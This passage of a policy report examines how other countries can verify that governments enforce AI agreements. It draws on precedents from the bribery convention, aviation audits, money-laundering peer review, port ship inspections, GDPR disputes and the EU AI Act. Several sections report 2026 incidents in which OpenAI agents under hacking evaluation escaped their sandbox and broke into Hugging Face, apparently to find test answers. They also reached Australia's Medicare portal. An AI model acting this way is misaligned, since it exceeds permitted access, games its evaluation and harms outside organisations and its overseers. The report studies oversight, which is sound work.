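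Britain tested Article 5 in December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker. Saudi officials had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The government said it acted for national security, which the article does not mention, and in 2008 Britain's highest court ruled that the decision was lawful. American prosecutors also pursued BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 and paid $400 million.

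For most of the convention's history, the United States was its leading enforcer. In 2022 Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, counted only two of 47 countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the US foreign-bribery law for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to review existing ones. His stated reason was that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. New guidelines in June let prosecutors resume, and the priorities included cases where American companies had lost business to foreign competitors that paid bribes.

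Chayes and Chayes's explanations don't fit this case well. The rule was clear, the prosecutors were the most experienced in the world, and Congress had not changed the law. The president had decided that enforcing the rule was bad for the country, which is how a government in the first table reasons. Not every country followed the pause, and Britain, France and Switzerland responded in March by setting up a joint anti-corruption task force.

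### Pressures in China and the United States

Some plans for an AI treaty rely on national regulators that are independent of politicians. This is unrealistic for China. Its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also an office of the Communist Party. If the Party's leaders decided that a lab mattered more than an agreement, the regulator would not have the power to refuse.

Regulators that depend on the country's leadership can also enforce rules very forcefully. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators shortly before. Foreign governments can therefore believe that China is able to restrain its biggest companies, but they have trouble predicting when it will choose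 to.

Local officials have their own reasons not to enforce. Cities and provinces compete for AI labs and data centres, and economic growth helps an official's career. If a lab were its province's most famous company, officials might warn it before an inspection or help with its paperwork. Something similar happened with air pollution in China. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the city's air monitors with gauze to get cleaner readings, and a court later jailed them. The central government made more progress once it sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local governments.

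In an agreement with China, requiring a competent central inspectorate and evidence that outsiders can check would work better than requiring independent regulators. China's civil nuclear industry is a modest precedent, since its regulators answer to a government led by the Communist Party, yet China still accepts some IAEA inspections.

The same advice applies to the United States. The bribery order showed that a president can suspend enforcement of a law without asking Congress. American companies also have many ways to influence the rules before enforcement begins, and Lancieri expects some AI companies to try to capture the regulatory framework. Federal officials want the United States to stay ahead of China, which gives them a reason to listen to these companies.

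States face local pressure too. California's governor vetoed the first bill on frontier AI safety and signed a second only after its sponsor softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only if someone is killed or injured or the harm is catastrophic.

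### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report this under California's new law because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running.

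California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued anyway on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance", an old legal category for activities that endanger the public (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

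OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The state argues that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

The suit shows that a state can act when the federal government relies on voluntary promises. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the incident. Because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco, a judge could order changes inside the lab, which no Australian or Italian regulator could easily do. The state is suing on behalf of Californians, but an order to monitor agents better would also protect people in other countries.

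Other states are also putting pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers about the Hugging Face breach. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users.

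Most of these states have much less to lose than California if OpenAI slows down, so their incentives resemble those of importing countries, even though they are in the developer's own country. Having many enforcers also makes it more likely that at least one will act. If ten enforcers each had a 70% chance of ignoring a breach, and decided independently, all ten would ignore it only about 3% of the time.

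Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a regulator in other ways. They usually follow an incident, and an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google. Nuisance law is also vague, so a judge with no particular training in AI may have to decide what a safe test looks like. Californian local governments won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but the final settlement of $305 million took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, and the OpenAI case would end in 2045 if it took as long.

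The federal government can also obstruct state enforcement. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Suits based on older laws such as public nuisance are a less obvious target, but Congress could pass a federal AI law that blocked them too. A foreign government that counted on California to enforce an AI agreement would be relying on a state that had never signed it and that Washington could overrule.

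## How other countries can check that a government enforces

Other countries can check in several ways whether a government enforces a rule it has accepted. An international body can audit every national regulator, or members can review one another. A powerful country can send its own auditors abroad. Importing states can also bypass the regulator and inspect foreign products as they arrive. Aviation, finance and shipping have used these methods for decades, and each misses different things.

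### Central audits of aviation regulators

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has audited national regulators since 1999. Its auditors assess the regulator, which is responsible for checking the airlines. They work through a standard list of questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. According to the law firm Deneys, a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors are satisfied.

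ICAO also sorts its findings into eight "critical elements", which run roughly from passing a law to applying it at airports. At the end of 2024 the average score was 67.71%, according to ICAO (2025). Countries scored lowest on the three elements closest to enforcement: resolving safety problems (57%), surveillance (63%) and qualified staff (63%). ICAO reported in July 2026 that the average had risen to 69% by 2025, but that the same three weaknesses remained.

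Member states lend ICAO many of its auditors. The United States and China both lend auditors for long periods, and both accepted full audits of their own regulators in 2024. This is encouraging for AI audits, although aviation auditors have fewer chances to learn secrets that a rival company could use.

Anyone can look up a country's scores on ICAO's website and compare them with the world average. ICAO can also declare a "significant safety concern", which its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* (2025) describes as an urgent deficiency that poses an immediate risk. The finding is about the regulator and, according to ICAO's *USOAP Results*, does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO shares the details with every member state, and each decides whether to act.

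At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were unresolved, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018. ICAO also audits aviation security separately, and it posted its 24 unresolved concerns from those audits, about 11 countries, only on a secure portal. An AI body would have to choose between publishing its concerns and restricting access to them, because a public report that a country's labs were badly guarded would also help thieves.

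The main weakness of the safety audits is their age. ICAO completed 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, or twelve a year. At that pace it would need more than fifteen years to re-audit the 187 countries it has audited so far. Old scores do not expire, though the deputy director in charge of the audits said in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) that there was a clear need to explore a time limit. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose, by 11 points on average. Another 17 fell, by an average of 17 points, which means those countries' published scores had been too high until the auditors returned.

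Countries also postpone audits. In 2025, ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities and recorded seven postponements. Under an escalation procedure it has now adopted, ICAO can formally demand information from a country that keeps delaying and then, if appropriate, issue a significant safety concern. An AI body should copy this rule from the start. Otherwise, the governments with the most to hide would delay their audits the longest.

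Follow-up visits can make a country look better than a fresh audit would. In April 2026, Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after ICAO checked its progress, African Pilot (2026) reported. Nigeria may well have improved that much, but these visits check whether a country has corrected the faults that auditors found last time, so they are much more likely to raise its score than to reveal new problems.

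A regulator can also satisfy auditors with procedures that it doesn't really use. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a process makes a difference in practice or exists only formally, to prepare them for new audit questions introduced in August 2026, 27 years into its audit programme. Faults that auditors find may also go unfixed. In 2025, ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985.

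ICAO credits the audits with some of the fall in fatal accidents since the late 1990s. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period, and ICAO's comparison does not separate their effects from those of the audits.

### Peer review of money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its members check one another. A team of officials from other countries, typically from finance ministries, police forces and bank regulators, reads the laws of the country under review and then spends about two weeks there interviewing officials and bankers. The team drafts a report, the government replies, and the full membership debates the text before the FATF publishes it.

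Reviewers give each country two sets of grades. They grade technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the required laws and institutions, against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They grade effectiveness, meaning whether those laws produce the intended results, on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low". On company ownership, for example, a technical compliance grade depends on whether the law requires somebody to record who really controls a company, while an effectiveness grade depends on whether a detective can get that information in time to use it.

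Countries get much better grades for their laws than for the results. In April 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. About half of the 120 countries assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were achieving the intended outcome. And 97% received one of the two lower grades for getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering.

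The gap between laws and enforcement exists partly because a parliament can copy a law in a few months, while training financial investigators takes years. Governments also know when the reviewers are coming, and a bad report can put them on a public list that worries banks and investors, so they hurry bills through beforehand. Effectiveness is also harder to measure, since few convictions can mean little crime or little policing. The scales for rating laws and effectiveness are not equivalent, so stricter marking of effectiveness may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

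The United States shows how the grades can mislead. In 2016 reviewers gave it the lowest grade on company ownership for both law and results. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and in March 2024, soon after the law took effect, the FATF raised the legal grade to "largely compliant". A year later the Treasury said it would not enforce the requirement against American companies, and then exempted them. The better grade did not lapse automatically. Follow-up reports between full reviews had changed grades for law, but reviewers updated grades for results only at the next full review, often many years later.

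FATF reviewers have the same reason to go easy on one another as the Basel Committee's assessors. Publishing the whole report helps because outsiders can check the grade against the evidence.

An AI agreement would benefit from copying the separate grades for results. Reviewers could check how quickly the regulator hears about serious incidents, how often it acts on whistleblowers' complaints, and whether the models it approves pass when someone else retests them. A government could prepare for such a review only by having its regulator enforce the rules.

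### One country's auditors

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has rated foreign regulators against ICAO's standards since 1992. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, and publishes a rating of Category 1 or Category 2 for each. Airlines from a Category 1 country can expand their American services normally. Those from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

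In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 after an assessment that had begun the previous October. The downgrade barred Mexican airlines from opening new routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Delta also had to remove its flight numbers from flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. Mexico amended its aviation law and addressed the FAA's findings with American technical help. It regained Category 1 in September 2023, after almost 28 months, compared with four months for an earlier downgrade in 2010.

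Mexico's government treated this rating as urgent, which suggests that one rich importer can get a regulator's attention faster than a low ICAO score can. The disadvantage is that the FAA works for a country with its own airlines, which could expand while their Mexican competitors could not. Nothing suggests that this was the FAA's motive, but if an American AI regulator downgraded a foreign one, people would be right to ask whose developers gained. The method also hardly works against the United States, because few countries could threaten it with a downgrade that mattered.

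The European Union is one importer large enough to try checking other governments' enforcement. Its June 2026 list of airlines banned from its airspace included 126 from 16 countries because their national authorities oversaw them poorly, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Another 22 were certified in Russia, and six more were banned for their own safety failings. The EU bases its decisions on international standards, chiefly ICAO's, according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*. Yet at the end of 2024 ICAO had significant safety concerns, its most serious warning, about only six countries, so the EU evidently distrusts some regulators well before ICAO issues that warning.

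The same update removed all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines, which had been on the list for nearly 20 years. The removal followed reforms to the country's oversight, according to Rus Tourism News' *EU Removes Kyrgyz Airlines From Air Safety Blacklist After 20 Years* (2026). Mexico recovered its rating much sooner, perhaps because it started with a stronger regulator and had far more flights at stake.

### Inspecting ships in port

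A merchant ship follows the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, and the owner can choose almost any country, including landlocked Mongolia, whose registry is run from Singapore. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. Registries earn fees from ships, which gives them a reason not to be too strict.

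In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil on the coast of Brittany. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, which Canada has since joined. Members inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. They choose ships by risk, based on factors such as age, type and the registry's record. Inspectors check the certificates and walk round the ship. If something looks wrong they inspect more thoroughly, and they can hold the ship in port until the owner repairs serious faults. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, detain the ship in about 4% of them, and publish the names of detained ships.

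The Paris group has long used these inspections to grade the registries as well, with white, grey and black lists. It took a detention rate of 7% as its benchmark and allowed for luck. If a registry's ships had N inspections over three years, it went on the black list when its detentions exceeded

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The last term allows for chance. A registry with 100 inspections was blacklisted at 12 detentions, a rate of 12%. One with 1,000 inspections was blacklisted at 84, or 8.4%, because chance is less likely to produce a high detention rate in a large sample. To reach the white list, a registry had to be as far below the benchmark as the blacklist threshold was above it. The group did not grade registries with fewer than 30 inspections.

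This method let European governments judge Liberia's enforcement without asking Liberia for any documents. It also gave registries a reason to improve, because ships from badly graded registries face more inspections, which take up their owners' time. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list. The worst records mostly belong to small registries that compete for old ships.

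However, port inspectors can check only what is visible during their visit. They had examined the Maltese-registered tanker *Erika* several times before it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, but corroded steel inside a tank is hard to see on a routine inspection. The system also misses ships that never call at a well-run port.

### What an importing state can see of a model

Unlike a port inspector, who can walk into a ship's engine room, a country that imports AI can usually only give a model prompts and study its answers. But if a model that the American regulator approved helps a tester plan a chemical attack, Australia can still discover the problem without American permission. If a developer publishes the model itself for download, foreign testers can examine it more closely and for as long as they like.

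Testing the finished product doesn't show whether the developer followed the rules while making it, or what the developer runs internally. The OpenAI agents that got into Australia's Medicare portal and into Hugging Face were both running inside the company, so foreign governments could have tested ChatGPT every day that summer without learning about either incident.

There are also too few frontier models to grade a regulator the way the Paris group grades registries. Suppose a regulator approves ten models in three years, and other countries test them all. By the Paris formula, three would have to fail before anyone could rule out bad luck. Even if the regulator were so lax that each model had a 20% chance of failing, three or more would fail only about a third of the time. A registry with the same failure rate across 300 ships would almost certainly go on the black list. Testers could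 get a larger sample by counting every update and specialised version of a model. But a developer's versions share many faults, so testers would learn less from thirty of them than from thirty separate models.

### Looking inside the lab

Most of the methods researchers have proposed for checking data centres and labs would establish whether a developer obeyed a rule. Judging the regulator takes a second step, such as comparing the findings with the regulator's own records. For example, if cloud providers' records list twelve training runs above a licensing threshold and the national regulator's register lists only nine, an examiner can ask for the files on the other three. The regulator may have a good explanation, such as a different way of counting computation, but it can no longer claim that there were no runs to examine.

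*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a country declares and making sure that it has left nothing out. The paper proposes six largely independent kinds of check, so that if one fails, others may still catch a violation. One relies on security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to record the data passing between them and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

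*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware-based mechanisms and rated how close each is to working. The table combines the two assessments and adds what each tool could reveal about a regulator.

| Tool | What it could show about the home regulator | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Whether it knew about every large training run | Usable now, one provider at a time |
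| Electricity metering | Whether its register leaves out a large data centre | Usable now for rough detection |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether it checked that a training run matched the developer's declaration | Research and engineering needed |
| Meters built into chips | Whether it accepted false figures for computation | Research; no working prototype |
| Independent evaluators | Whether its test results hold up when someone repeats them | In use, where developers agree |
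| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Whether it ignored a warning or dropped a case | Nearly ready; reliability unknown |

Cloud records are the obvious place to start, because providers already keep them for billing. They cover the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the power drawn. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when everyone cooperates. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs, it would correctly flag 190 training runs but also flag 490 other jobs. The records also don't cover companies that train models in their own data centres, as several leading developers can.

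Electricity use can help reveal a large training run, which draws a lot of power for a long time. But climate models and other scientific computing do the same, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would give a false alarm. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of specialised AI chips, each with a unique identifier. An inspector could then compare the chips a country has bought with the data centres its regulator says it oversees.

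Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, a meter that reliably counted a chip's operations would let foreign inspectors check a developer's figures without reading its code. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to settle disputes between governments. Ansari cites an estimate that proper meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had begun when the review appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

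The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation, and Ansari found that none of them had an independent technical way to check those figures. A foreign examiner who asked the American regulator how it knew the size of a training run would probably learn that the figure came from the company.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They outlined a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, though many of the devices have yet to be built and tested. Their checks are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they suit rules on training but not incidents like the Medicare breach, in which a finished model caused the trouble.

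Independent evaluators can catch more of these problems if they can access the models a lab uses internally. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, which they could withdraw.

None of these tools can reveal why a regulator closed a case, so other governments have to rely on insiders to tell them. An engineer at the lab may know that the company ignored a required test, and an investigator at the regulator may know that a minister asked for the file. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but consider their effect uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew and each independently had a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 78%. If only five people knew, it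 would be 14%. Whistleblowers therefore offer better protection against routine neglect at a lab than against a private conversation between a minister and the head of the regulator.

A national hotline is of little use to someone reporting the national regulator, so an AI agreement should let staff write directly to a central body and bar governments from punishing them for it. Baker and colleagues would keep such reports narrow and private, which should also make governments more likely to accept them.

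### A first country index

In November 2026 researchers tried something like an ICAO audit for AI, using only public documents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation based in Beijing, where two of the project's three leaders work. The third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, co-wrote the IAIO proposal.

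The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a law on reporting AI incidents and whether anyone has handled a report. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They did not combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking.

One indicator covers mutual recognition, disputes and cross-border enforcement. A country reaches tier B if, since 2024, it has taken part in a joint investigation or similar cooperation on AI with another country, or if its courts or regulators have ruled on a foreign AI provider. Tier A requires both, plus either a way to handle cross-border complaints or a compliance check on foreign services. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, reached tier A or S.

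About two-thirds of countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy models. This overall pattern resembles what the FATF and ICAO have found.

The index does more than count laws. The researchers state that adopting a rule is not the same as implementing it, and several of the higher tiers require a record of an investigation, penalty or exercise. But the index counts these actions, not their results. Italy's unpaid fine against Clearview came too early to count, but an identical fine today would help a country reach a higher tier even if the company never paid. On some indicators, a regulator that opened one case in two years could score as well as one that opened fifty.

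The cross-border indicator also mostly measures what countries do about foreign companies. Importing states would rather know whether a home regulator acts against domestic companies that cause harm abroad. Only the question about joint investigations and assistance comes close to covering this. The United States could score well on the indicator without ever having penalised OpenAI for an incident in Australia.

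Relying on public documents creates another bias. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence, so, as they acknowledge, a government that publishes a great deal has an advantage over one that works quietly. The researchers had no right to see files or question officials, and no government has to respond to the grades it receives. The list of members and contributors includes several companies that regulators would have to oversee, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. This is a reason for caution, even though the criteria are public and anyone can check a tier against them.

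To turn the index into an audit, an international body would need access to a sample of closed cases and to the people who closed them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting safe and fair AI. Auditing its members would go far beyond that, but there is a similar precedent in aviation. ICAO's safety assessments began in 1996 as a voluntary programme with confidential results and became compulsory three years later.

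## When a central body can overrule a national regulator: the European Union

An audit may reveal that a national regulator is ignoring a rule, but someone still has to enforce it. A central body can do so if it has a backup power, which is the right to overrule or replace a national regulator that fails to act. The European Union has created backup powers in privacy law and banking, and in August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, began enforcing part of the EU's AI law itself. The EU is the closest working test for an AI agreement because European authorities apply common rules to many of the companies that build frontier models.

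### One lead regulator for each company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main European office. This lead authority investigates the company, drafts the decision and imposes any fine. The company avoids 27 parallel investigations, but people in the other 26 countries depend on a regulator whose government may want to stay on good terms with the company.

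Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI. Most of these companies had moved their European headquarters to Dublin before the GDPR existed, attracted by a 12.5% tax on profits, an English-speaking workforce and the other technology companies already there. Foreign multinationals pay most of Ireland's corporation tax, so the country has a lot to lose if they leave. The DPC also had only about 30 staff in 2014, though it had more than 200 by the end of 2023.

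The other authorities can intervene before a decision becomes final:

1. The lead authority sends its draft to every authority whose residents the case substantially affects.
2. They have four weeks to object, for example because the draft overlooks a breach or the fine is too small.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities.
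4. The board has one month, or two in a complex case, to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it gets two more weeks, in which a simple majority is enough.
5. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

The lead authority can't veto the outcome, but it issues the decision, so the company receives an order from a regulator with undisputed power over its European office.

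Between 2020 and 2023 the board settled nine disputes this way, eight of them over Irish drafts. In one of the Irish cases, the DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the board's ruling the fine was €225 million. In the ninth dispute, France had planned to fine the hotel group Accor €100,000, Poland objected that this was too little, and the final fine was €600,000.

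### The Meta transfer case

Under European law, a company may send personal data abroad only if it remains well protected there. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that American intelligence agencies could access Facebook users' data in the United States. The dispute led the EU's highest court to strike down two successive data agreements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. Facebook, later renamed Meta, kept sending the data under standard contracts.

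The DPC opened a new inquiry in August 2020. In its draft decision of July 2022, it found the transfers unlawful and proposed to make Meta suspend them, but not to fine it. It argued that suspension would solve the problem and that adding a fine would be disproportionate.

Authorities in Austria, France, Germany and Spain objected, arguing that Meta should be fined for what it had already done. The DPC disagreed and referred the dispute to the board in January 2023. In April the board told the DPC to impose a fine and to set the starting point for calculating it between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum.

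Meta's worldwide turnover in 2022 was about €110 billion, so the maximum fine, 4% of turnover, was about €4.4 billion, and the lowest starting point was about €0.9 billion. The DPC chose €1.2 billion, a record at the time. It also gave Meta about five months to suspend the transfers and six to stop keeping unlawfully transferred data in the United States.

Meta appealed, and it never had to stop the transfers. In July 2023, three months before the deadline, the Commission approved a new data agreement with the United States, which removed the reason for the suspension. The board could raise the fine from zero to €1.2 billion, but it couldn't stop the Commission from making that political decision.

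### Delay, and regulators that never decide

The Meta inquiry took almost 33 months, most of them before the board was involved.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Irish investigation and draft | August 2020 to July 2022 | 22 months |
| Objections and attempts to agree | July 2022 to January 2023 | 6 months |
| The board's ruling | January to April 2023 | 12 weeks |
| Final Irish decision | April to May 2023 | 4 weeks |

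Meta caused some of the delay with a challenge in an Irish court that held up the inquiry until May 2021. But the law set no deadline for the first stage, although it set one for the board and one for the final decision.

A regulator that never writes a draft is a bigger problem, because other authorities then have nothing to object to. The GDPR has an emergency procedure for this, and Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used it in July 2023. Its authority banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target adverts at them without their consent. The ban could last only three months, the limit for an authority that acts without the lead regulator. Meta didn't comply, so from August the authority fined it a million kroner a day, or nearly €90,000. It also asked the board for help, and in late October the board gave the DPC two weeks to impose a ban in every country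 that applies the GDPR.

The board had refused a similar request in 2021. Hamburg's authority wanted an urgent order to stop Facebook using data from WhatsApp, but the board found too little evidence of a breach and asked the DPC to investigate. The board has no investigators of its own, so in a case like this it has to rely on the regulator that the complaint is about.

A new EU regulation, adopted in late 2025, sets deadlines for the first stage. From April 2027, a lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft, plus up to 12 more in the most complex cases. With the extension, the 22 months that the DPC spent on the Meta case would still be lawful, but that is too slow for frontier models.

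By early 2026, however, Ireland's DPC accounted for more than half of all GDPR fines by value, over €4 billion, although companies have appealed and it has collected little of the money. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, and no other authority objected to its draft decision. The DPC may have become stricter because it expected the board to overrule a lenient draft, or because it had more staff and experience. If the first explanation is right, a central body's power to overrule national regulators can influence them even when it isn't used.

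### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act divides enforcement by type of technology rather than assigning a lead authority as the GDPR does. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most advanced ones. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The French authority can act against any AI system on sale in France, so a product's maker can't choose a lenient regulator by opening an office in Dublin. If another country objects to a French measure, the Commission decides whether it was justified. But this procedure begins only after a regulator has acted. If a national authority ignores a dangerous system, the Commission's main remedy is to take the country to court, as it threatened to do over diesel emissions.

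Many governments were late even in setting up the system. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A country could have a working authority without having sent this notice, so the figure may overstate the delay. Still, the day after enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warned that enforcement would depend on members designating authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

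EU lawmakers amended the Act just before then, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). They postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, by 16 months to December 2027. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk systems, such as medical devices, got an extra year, until August 2028.

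The amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The office now enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for any system whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, when OpenAI sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the office is responsible for both. Governments gave themselves more time for the rules that national authorities enforce, while giving the office more responsibility for the biggest companies.

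### The AI Office's first four months

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. That spring OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the EU would ensure it got this access, if needed, once the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

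Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, require access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the European market, and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that it can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. A regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* requires the Commission to let a company see the file and respond to the preliminary findings before fining it.

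The European Commission says in its guidance that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use its formal powers where these are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

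OpenAI and Anthropic got closer attention because of the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office then sent them formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

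On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then California had sued OpenAI. The Commission has moved much faster than the DPC did in the Meta case, but it has not yet reached a decision.

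The Commission may also lack the legal power to punish these incidents. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told the press in October that this exempts the companies' tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "development", as well as from sale and use. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be easier if the models involved were already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market. If a court sides with the companies, the EU's central enforcer will be able to impose heavy fines but will have no authority over some of the most worrying accidents.

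### Who tells the AI Office, and who works there

高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. But Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public (Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials were better placed to know, but in both accounts the information came from the companies.

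The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, members of the public, and businesses that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert it to a dangerous model. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. These channels could help the office decide where to look, but they are less useful for checking developers' own declarations, on which many of the strictest duties depend. In November, three campaign groups and several academics and politicians published an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including figures for training computation.

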